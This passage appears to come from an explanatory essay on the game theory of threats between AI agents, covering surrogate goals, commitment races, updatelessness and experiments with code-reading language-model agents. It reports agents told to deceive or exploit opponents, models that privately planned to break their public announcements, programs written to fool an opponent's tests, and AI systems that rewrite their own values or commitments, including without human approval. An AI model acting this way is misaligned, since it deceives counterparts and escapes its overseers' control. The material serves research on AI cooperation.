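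How much waste the guarantee removes depends on p. The players' combined loss from a clash averages 6 at p = 0.5 and 12 if punishment is certain, compared with 4 at (0, −4). DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be raised in general, because players with certain beliefs may fail to agree on anything better even if their programs renegotiate repeatedly.

Renegotiation does not prevent extortion. If a committed threatener plays against a discerning target, the default outcome is (4, −4). This outcome is efficient, so any replacement that helped the target would hurt the threatener.

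The proof requires each player to be certain that others won't punish renegotiation. In particular, a program that doesn't renegotiate must respond to a renegotiation program just as it would to that program's default. A threatener could violate this assumption by raising p whenever the target's code contains a renegotiation rule. Each player must also be certain that adding the outcomes described above won't cause the other program to withdraw concessions from its own set. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that there is no reason for a program to do this, because the additions never make the other player strictly better off at the first player's expense.

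The players must also know each other's payoffs, submit their programs at the same time, and be able to check the structure of the code they read. When they expect to do equally well either way, they must choose the more accommodating program. If one player commits first, the decision to include a renegotiation rule might reveal private information, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave that case open.

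Renegotiation can also make threats more attractive. Without it, threats at p = 0.5 benefit the threatener on average only if more than a fifth of targets concede. If every target who refuses renegotiates to (0, −4), a failed threat leaves the threatener no worse off than making no threat, so threats benefit the threatener on average if any targets concede. The improvement is safe for any given pair of default programs, but owners who know about renegotiation may choose different defaults.

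### The temptation to refuse more often

Surrogate goals create a stronger version of this problem for the target's owner. Suppose her program treats real and surrogate threats alike, and she must choose whether it always concedes or always refuses. Conceding loses 4 against either kind of threat. Refusing loses 5 on average against a real threat and nothing against a surrogate one, so refusing is better when more than a fifth of threats are surrogate threats.

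A threatener's owner who expects this would rather commit to real threats first than make surrogate ones, so that the target has a reason to concede. If each side thinks it committed first, one to real threats and the other to refusing them, the threatener may carry out a real punishment, which surrogate goals are meant to prevent.

Owners might become more aggressive without intending to. If many of them send out programs and copy the most successful ones, refusal will spread once surrogate threats are common, because programs that refuse them keep the 4 and suffer no harm. Threateners will then gain less from accepting surrogates. That seems good when the other side is making threats, but the same reasoning applies to bargaining with people who have something useful to offer. Someone who might build a bridge and charge a toll could stay away if travellers had become much tougher negotiators,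 leaving everyone worse off.

An obvious remedy is for the target's owner to commit to choosing a refusal rate as if only real threats existed, then applying it to surrogate threats as well. Threateners would accept surrogates only from targets whose owners had done this. A threatener who reads the final program can confirm that it treats the two kinds of threat alike, but not that its owner chose the refusal rate this way. She would have to show what rate she would have chosen in a world where nobody had thought of surrogate goals, which may be very different from her own.

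Defenders of surrogate goals accept the requirement but think some situations satisfy it. An agent that immediately adopts a surrogate goal will make all its later decisions with that goal, so it won't be tempted to treat surrogate threats as harmless. An isolated dispute also gives the owner few chances to adjust her other choices. For example, two parties could send lawyers whose contracts pay them according to the modified payoffs, as if burning money hurt the client. A client might privately beg her lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have good reason to ignore her. She could still hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place, unless she used her usual lawyer or couldn't tell which lawyers were aggressive.

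In its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It proposes two conditions that a counterpart might insist on before taking part. "Participation independence" requires a player to make the same demands whether or not the counterpart takes part. "Foreknowledge independence" requires her to make the same demands whether or not she expects the counterpart to take part. A renegotiation program can meet the first condition because its default program makes the same demands of everyone. The second is harder to check because it concerns what the owner expected when she wrote the default.

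If counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence, it may matter whether the surrogate goal or the bargaining policy comes first. An agent that already has the surrogate goal when it decides how much to demand has something to lose from surrogate threats. An owner who sets the demands before adding the goal has nothing at stake in those threats, so the owner is more likely to demand too much.

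### Promises that others can check afterwards

Giving a representative a surrogate goal requires other players to trust an unusual fact about how it makes decisions. They can check this by reading the code if the representative is a short program, but not if it is a diplomat or a government. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that use only promises whose breach others could detect by watching the game. Courts or damage to a player's reputation could then enforce these promises.

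One such promise is disarmament, in which players give up certain actions. Deciding whether any disarmament is a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete. The task is easier if players can credibly reveal what they would have done. If all of them can, they can agree to replace each bad outcome with a better one, much as renegotiation programs do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a safe Pareto improvement then exists whenever the original game has an inefficient outcome after dominated actions are removed.

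Players who can't reveal their plans can use a token game. They first agree which real actions will follow from each combination of moves, then write down their moves and reveal them together. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never choose to concede, since swerving is always better.

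The players agree to play a token version of the game in which each payoff is half the original plus 2.5. In this version, a crash gives each player −2, mutual swerving gives each 4, and a lone darer gets 5 while the other player gets 3. If player 1 is the lone darer, they can produce these payoffs by having player 2 concede and player 1 hand over 3 of the 8. For a token crash, they choose at random between a real crash and mutual swerving. Each player should write down the move they would otherwise have made, and neither can end up worse off.

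No token game of this kind helps in the threat game. A token game keeps the players' incentives the same only if each player's new payoffs are a fixed multiple of the old ones plus a constant. The outcomes (0, 0) and (4, −4) are both efficient, so neither can change without making a player worse off. The multiple must therefore be 1 and the constant 0 for both players, which makes the token punishment as bad as the real one. Side payments don't help, because the players' combined payoff in both outcomes is already at its maximum. A surrogate goal gets around this restriction because the target's program values burning differently than its owner does.

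An outsider can also get around it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can sell a financial contract tied to the token game's result, a safe Pareto improvement exists in almost every game where the players' combined payoff varies between outcomes. Suppose the payoffs in the running example are amounts of money. The owners agree that whenever the threatener would have punished a refusal, the target will instead pay an outsider 10 and the threatener will pay the outsider 2. An outsider who thinks this has a 10 per cent chance of happening would pay up to 1.2 for the contract in advance. If the owners split 1.2 equally, each is 0.6 better off in every outcome, and their incentives don't change. For example, successful extortion now gives them (4.6, −3.4).

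Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often each method works in randomly generated games. Their new methods, especially payments between players, produced safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the improvements were larger.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues were the first to give surrogate goals to AI agents built on language models. Their agents must treat a threat to burn money as seriously as an equally severe threat to harm the user.

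The team used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then corrected and filtered them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of money. Every scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener promises, for example, to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

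They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompting:** the instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it responds to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version. Each step is a separate conversation.
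- **Three steps with trained translation:** this works the same way, except that further training prepares the model for the rewriting step.

A model that can identify a threat as a surrogate may refuse more often, because the user won't suffer. The three-step method addresses this by using separate conversations, so that the model making the decision receives only an ordinary threat. The redirecting program above works the same way, with ORIGINAL in the role of the model that responds.

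The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old. The team fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The team rewrote the basic instructions to produce more varied responses and to discourage giving in to pointless threats. The results therefore don't show how these models respond to threats without such instructions.

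For each scenario, the team sampled 20 responses to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared how often it gave in to the ordinary threat before they added the surrogate goal with how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterward. They measured the average squared difference between the two probabilities, corrected for the noise from using only 20 samples. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

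Across models, fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step method was a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged. However, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning worked better when GPT-3.5 was trained on its own earlier responses than on GPT-4's.

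A surrogate goal should change only how a model responds to threats. To test this, the team wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for an ordinary reason, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash, and the model could prevent it.

| Method | Typical change in responses when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompting, with written reasoning | a little over 5 points |
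| Fine-tuning | about 9 points |
| Simple prompting, without written reasoning | more than 10 points |

Simple prompting also lowered some models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues favour the three-step method because it matches the intended responses almost as well as fine-tuning and has the fewest side effects.

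The experiments tested only the target's behavior, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or switch to burning money. The target could only give in or refuse, whereas in practice a business facing negative advertising might pay for positive advertising in reply. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The team suggests measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

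### Keeping the option open

If safe Pareto improvements benefit everyone, capable AI systems might adopt them without help. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks they probably will, but worries that people or AI systems could rule them out by mistake before anyone has considered them. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could avoid this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone.

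The agenda has three parts. The first is to test whether current models reason badly about safe Pareto improvements or endorse commitments that would rule them out. The second is to work out which early decisions would prevent their use, and to tell AI companies about that risk. The third is to prepare for AI systems to do more of the research, partly by measuring which tasks they can handle. The group has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given plenty of background material. It also warns that interventions that make AI systems too reluctant to commit to anything could backfire, since surrogate goals are themselves commitments and may work only if they are made before other commitments.

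## Conditions that favour extortion or resistance

If nobody fixes the order in which owners commit, each has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done. Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem in a 2019 post, *The Commitment Races problem*.

### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, but give in to credible threats themselves unless they care enough about their reputation. An agent that commits early can therefore control one that commits late.

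In the running example, the target's owner has a strong incentive to commit early. Suppose she can submit a refuser now or wait and read the threatener's program. If she waits, the threatener's owner will see this and commit if he hasn't already, so she will concede and lose 4. If she submits the refuser now, she loses 5 on average if he has already committed and nothing if he hasn't. Submitting now is therefore better for her unless she thinks there is more than an 80 per cent chance that he has already committed.

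The threatener's owner gets 0 if he waits, because the target's owner will commit to refusing. Rushing gets him 4 if she hasn't committed and loses him 1 on average if she has, so he too should rush unless he puts the chance that she has committed above 80 per cent. If each owner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other has committed, both will rush and their programs will clash. If punishment is certain, the limits fall to 40 per cent for her and 67 per cent for him, so she becomes the more cautious.

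According to Kokotajlo, who commits "first" in this sense depends mostly on what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, rather than on when it acts. An owner who predicts that her opponent will commit and adapts to that prediction has in effect moved second, even if the opponent hasn't submitted anything yet. Both sides are therefore under pressure to commit before they have thought carefully. Both would gain if they learned more first, but each gains by ending its deliberation a little earlier than the other.

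The race can end badly even if nobody intends to extort anything. In one of his examples, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another formula for a fair division. When they meet years later, each classifies the other as a bully and they go to war.

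One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that a program can acquire a lifelong commitment by altering its code, which people can't do on a whim. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, and people do fight when no authority restrains them. He illustrates the danger of early commitment with a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone very badly if she had been able to commit to it. He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is big.

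### What updatelessness solves

An updateless agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning certain facts. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they pay you $1,000, but only if they predict you would have paid after heads. Once you see heads, paying gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays.

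An updateless target doesn't seem to need to race to commit first, because it can read a committed threatener's code and still refuse if refusing was the better policy before it read anything. Updatelessness also helps protect an agent in Retro Blackmail, where the blackmailer acts on a prediction.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto argues that updateless agents still face the commitment race in another form. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best according to its starting beliefs. If it starts out believing that opponents will probably back down, it chooses an aggressive policy, and two such agents will clash. An agent that adapts to what it learns can avoid the clash, but like any adaptive program, it lets the other side set the terms.

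The target's choice in the threat game depends heavily on its starting beliefs. By the earlier threshold, refusing is the better policy at p = 0.5 if more than a fifth of committed threateners would stay away from known refusers. An updateless target that initially estimates this share at 30 per cent will refuse, and one that estimates it at 10 per cent will concede. Both follow the theory correctly, since it has no rule for choosing the initial estimate.

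Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they will react to it as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the problem is deciding in advance which actions should depend on which information. No rule settles this for every set of starting beliefs. That seems right for the threat game, where an updateless owner could write either a committed threatener or an unconditional refuser.

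Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. A smarter Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. As agents become smarter, they get better both at coordinating and at tricking each other out of a larger share. He accepts that coordination might improve faster, but regards that as an extra assumption.

Another commenter proposed a compromise in which agents respond to the results of their own calculations but stay updateless about what they observe. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so the race should stop. The commenter accepted that it would lose out in some situations. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that other agents may not respect it. In the threat game, an owner who deduced by reasoning alone that the threatener would commit would have to treat the commitment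 as settled and concede.

### Meeting a threatener nobody thought of

An agent may also commit before it has conceived of some possibilities. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, examines this problem in a game of Chicken. A predictor moves first, having perfectly predicted what Alice will do. If she would dare whatever it does, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve on seeing it dare, it dares and she gets −1. If they crash, she gets −10.

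Suppose a share C of predictors are "crazy" and always dare. A policy of always daring then gives Alice −10C on average, while swerving when the predictor dares gives her −1. She should therefore swerve if C is above 1/10.

Alice might make her commitment without having thought of crazy predictors, and the idea might occur to her only when she sees the predictor dare, which she had thought impossible. A "closed-minded" agent ignores the new idea and keeps to its original plan. An "open-minded" agent asks what its starting beliefs should have been, given what it can now conceive of, and follows whichever policy still available is best under those beliefs. If Alice is open-minded and now thinks C should have been above 1/10, she swerves.

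But an ordinary predictor can foresee this too, and can dare just to make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. A closed-minded Alice is safe from this trick but crashes into every predictor that really is crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can both always be optimal by the revised beliefs and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They prefer the open-minded rule despite the risk.

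A target's owner faces the same choice if she planned to refuse with only selective threateners in mind. If learning about committed threateners would change her policy, a threatener's owner has a reason to help her learn about them. The target's owner should be harder to persuade than Alice, however, because conceding reduces the target's loss only from 5 to 4 in the running example, while it reduces Alice's from 10 to 1. Conceding would be better for the target only if more than 80 per cent of threateners were ones that nothing deters.

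### Which programs spread

Owners may simply copy programs that do well instead of reasoning about any of this. Suppose programs from large populations of threateners and targets meet at random. The threateners are committed or selective, the targets are discerning or unconditional refusers, and each pair receives the same payoffs as when both owners submitted simultaneously. In the replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory, a program's share grows when its average payoff exceeds the average for its population.

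Let x be the share of threateners that are committed and y the share of targets that are discerning. A committed threatener averages 4y − (1 − y) = 5y − 1, and a selective one gets 0. A discerning target averages −4x and a refuser −5x. The shares therefore change at the rates

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5y − 1)

dy/dt = xy(1 − y).

Committed threateners spread once more than a fifth of targets are discerning. Refusers become less common as long as any committed threateners remain, because the second rate is never negative. Refusers can survive only if the committed threateners die out before the discerning share reaches a fifth.

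Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that (1 − x)/(y(1 − y)⁴) stays constant, which lets us work out how many committed threateners a population of mostly refusers can withstand.

| Discerning targets at the start | Committed threateners at the start must be below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 15% | 4% |
| 20% or more | refusal can't survive |

If both shares start at 10 per cent, for example, the discerning share rises to about 12 per cent before the committed threateners disappear, and refusal survives. If both start at 50 per cent, extortion takes over. Refusal survives from only about 6 per cent of all possible starting mixes.

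Refusal can also break down after it has spread through the population. Once the committed threateners are gone, discerning targets do as well as refusers, so their share can drift upwards. If it passes a fifth, a few new committed threateners are enough to start a takeover. Extortion does not have this weakness, because a few refusers or selective threateners who appear in a population of extortionists and discerning targets do worse than the rest.

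### When noise preserves refusal

The Ultimatum Game poses a similar puzzle, since people refuse offers even though doing so costs them money. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) examines whether refusal could survive if people learn by trial and error and sometimes make mistakes.

A small version of the ultimatum game has the same structure as the four programs. The proposer can make a high offer, which the responder always accepts and which gives each player 2, or a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if accepted and gives both nothing if refused. A low offer corresponds to a committed threat. It gives the proposer more on average than a high offer if more than two thirds of responders accept it. The share of responders who refuse low offers shrinks as long as anyone makes them.

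Gale and colleagues then added noise: a small fraction of each population mistakes the game for another one and learns the wrong strategy. These confused players split evenly between the two options. Confused proposers keep making low offers, which hurts responders who refuse. Confused responders pull the responder population towards an even split between accepting and refusing, to which a proposer's best reply is a high offer. Refusal can survive if the second effect is strong enough, which requires responders to be more than 3 + 2√2 (about 5.8) times as noisy as proposers. Only the ratio matters, so this holds even if mistakes are very rare.

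The result also requires that a low offer not be the proposer's best choice when responders are evenly split between accepting and refusing low offers. If an accepted low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, low offers would average 2.5 against such responders, more than the 2 from a high offer. Refusal would then disappear no matter how noisy the responders were.

The running example fails this requirement. Against an even split of discerning targets and refusers, a committed threatener averages 1.5 and a selective one gets 0. Noise of this kind pushes the discerning share above 20%, which helps extortion. Noise can protect refusal only if confused targets refuse more than 80% of the time. If they refuse 90% of the time and confused threateners split evenly, then by the same method, targets must be more than five times as noisy as threateners for noise to protect refusal.

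Responders could plausibly be much noisier than proposers, because people pay less attention to choices that matter little, and responders have little at stake when offers are low. Gale and colleagues simulated a full Ultimatum Game with 40 units to divide, in which standard theory predicts an offer of 1. When they made noise depend on the stakes and started from an even mix, proposers settled on offering 9 units under every setting they tried. With fixed noise, the usual offer was 9 if responders were ten times as noisy as proposers, 7 if both were equally noisy, and 2 or 3 if proposers were ten times as noisy.

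Targets have even less at stake when committed threateners are rare, so they should be much noisier than threateners. The outcome then depends mainly on what confused targets do. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring habits to the laboratory from everyday bargaining, where refusing a bad offer can build a reputation for toughness. Noise from targets would favour resistance if their owners were used to refusing, and extortion if they were used to complying.

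The Ultimatum Game's usefulness as a guide to threats depends on the payoffs. In the small version, refusal can persist with up to two thirds of responders willing to accept low offers, and a third of all starting mixes lead to high offers under the replicator dynamics without noise. Gale and colleagues contrast this with the Best Shot Game, in which two players each prefer the other to pay for something both will use. In that game, the equilibrium corresponding to refusal survives only if at most about 11 per cent of second movers would give way, and players in experiments ended up near the outcome that favours the first mover. The limit in the running example is 20 per cent, which is closer to that of the Best Shot Game. People's readiness to reject unfair offers is therefore weak evidence that refusal would survive against threats that the threatener loses little by making.

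### The cost of punishing

These conclusions change if punishing a target takes much more from the threatener's own payoff, for example 20 instead of 2, with p still at 0.5. Committed threateners then spread only if more than five sevenths of targets are discerning, and refusal survives for about 55 per cent of starting mixes, up from 6 per cent. Threateners also no longer gain when targets are evenly split, so random mistakes by targets can now help to preserve refusal.

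Punishing more often has no such effect. If punishment is certain, the threatener loses 2 per refusal and the threshold rises from a fifth to a third. But refusers lose 10 instead of 5, so discerning targets displace them much faster. The two changes nearly cancel out, and refusal survives in about 5 per cent of starting mixes.

### Targets that act together, and repeated encounters

Each owner who submits a refuser makes threats less profitable against everyone else, but when she meets a committed threatener she loses on average 1 more than a discerning target would. Owners therefore have a reason to let others submit the refusers.

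A group can remove the temptation to concede by fining members who do. If the threatened punishment has probability p = 0.5, any fine above 1 makes refusing the better choice, but if the punishment is certain, the fine must exceed 6. Readable code helps because members can check, before any threat arrives, that the others' programs will refuse.

Repetition gives a target another reason to refuse. At p = 0.5, refusing instead of conceding lowers her payoff by 1 on average, and each later demand she prevents saves her 4, so refusing is worthwhile if it has more than a one in four chance of preventing one later demand. But repetition also gives the threatener a reason to punish refusals. Punishing lowers his payoff by 1 on average, and it is worthwhile if it has more than a one in four chance of winning him one later concession.

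Certain punishment favours the threatener. The target gives up 6 to save 4 later, so resisting is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one demand, while the threatener gives up only 2 to gain 4. This fits Kokotajlo's view that reputation protects people from a schoolyard bully but may fail when threats are devastating. He adds that an agent who commits first can sometimes control the other's behaviour even in repeated games.

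When programs can read each other, a target's record adds nothing to what her current code shows. Her reputation matters only as evidence about which program she will submit next, so it helps most when the threatener's owner has to choose his program without seeing hers.

### Seeing only part of the code

When programs are only partly readable, a program may have some information about its opponent but be unable to predict exactly what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues give a condition under which such partial information makes no difference. A player has what they call "undetectable deviations" if, for any program the player submits and any action, another program would look the same to the opponent but take that action. In an equilibrium without randomisation, that player's action must be a best reply to the opponent's action. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibrium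 outcomes are exactly those of the base game.

In the threat game, this rules out wasteful outcomes, such as punishing a target that has conceded, but not extortion, which is already an equilibrium of the base game.

A target that can only test the threatener's program is in a worse position than one that can read it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player whose opponent sees only its behaviour on certain test inputs can change its behaviour on every other input unnoticed. The discerning target runs the threatener's code on the text of one particular refuser. A threatener's owner who knows this can write a program that punishes only that exact text. The discerning target then concedes, although it would not have been punished for refusing, and the threatener avoids the losses from punishing any refuser whose text differs even slightly. Testing the program on many different refusers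 would make this deception harder.

Drawing on earlier work, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that the ability to simulate another player can support cooperation where distrust is the only obstacle, but can also lower welfare by making new threats possible.

### Experiments with programs that read code

In two recent studies, programs that read each other's code competed. In the first, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, December 2025), language models wrote the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand strategic code by showing them 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates.

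The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84 per cent of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were significantly less accurate on programs that used random numbers. The target of a probabilistic threat may therefore misread the probability and refuse when it should concede, or the reverse. The models tested are now well behind the best available.

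Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents built on the open-weight model Kimi K2 write Python programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. A player gains 1 by picking up a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Each pair of agents played ten runs of ten stages. Before each new stage, an agent could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

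The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit their opponents but did not do much better than them. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and lost only a moderate amount to the others. When the researchers fed the average payoffs into replicator dynamics, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

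The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. But from the second stage on, only about 10 per cent of programs showed no response to the opponent's previous program. The agents had started to adapt by rewriting their programs between stages, instead of leaving the programs to adapt during play. An agent that can rewrite its program after every stage is committed for only one stage. If it made a threat that failed, it could drop the threat in the next stage, and the target would know this.

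In their November 2026 experiments, Duclaux and colleagues used eight fixed programs for a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Two always take the same action, four simulate the opponent, and two search for proofs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. With fully readable code, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which the players always cooperate, cooperate with probability 11/18, or always defect. Under the replicator dynamics, every simulated population that started from a random mix reached full cooperation.

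To study partial transparency, the team gave each program a set of probabilities for which program it was facing. A program cooperated if it had at least a probability α of facing an opponent it would cooperate with, where α measured its caution. The team measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

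Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With α at 0.8 and information about how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With α at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about the code's text. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency. Some results rest on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes depend on an open question in logic. Under the opposite assumption, about 96 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation when the code was fully readable.

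Neither study includes a game with a threat, and their results for the Prisoner's Dilemma don't carry over to one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates only with proven cooperators does well and leaves exploiters with nothing to gain. In the threat game, the program that responds most carefully to what it reads is the discerning target, and its success makes committed threats profitable. More transparency could therefore increase both cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and extortion in the threat game.

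The surrogate-goal experiments of Oesterheld and colleagues present threats in ordinary language. In one text, a man named Dominic proposes a deal over a city contract to a mayor, who knows that Dominic could hire a private investigator to find damaging information about him. When the mayor asks what happens if he refuses, Dominic only presses him to decide. The language model in the mayor's position has no code to read, and the threatener doesn't choose a strategy.

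Announcements are a poor substitute for readable code. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier language models play six repeated games in which each model made a private plan, announced an action publicly and then acted. Where deception was most common, the models had privately planned to break more than 90 per cent of the announcements they broke. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break almost every one in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting differences in payoff lasted from the first round to the last. A model that treats announcements as binding might concede to a threat that the other side never planned to carry out, whereas a program that could read the other side's code would see that the threat was empty.
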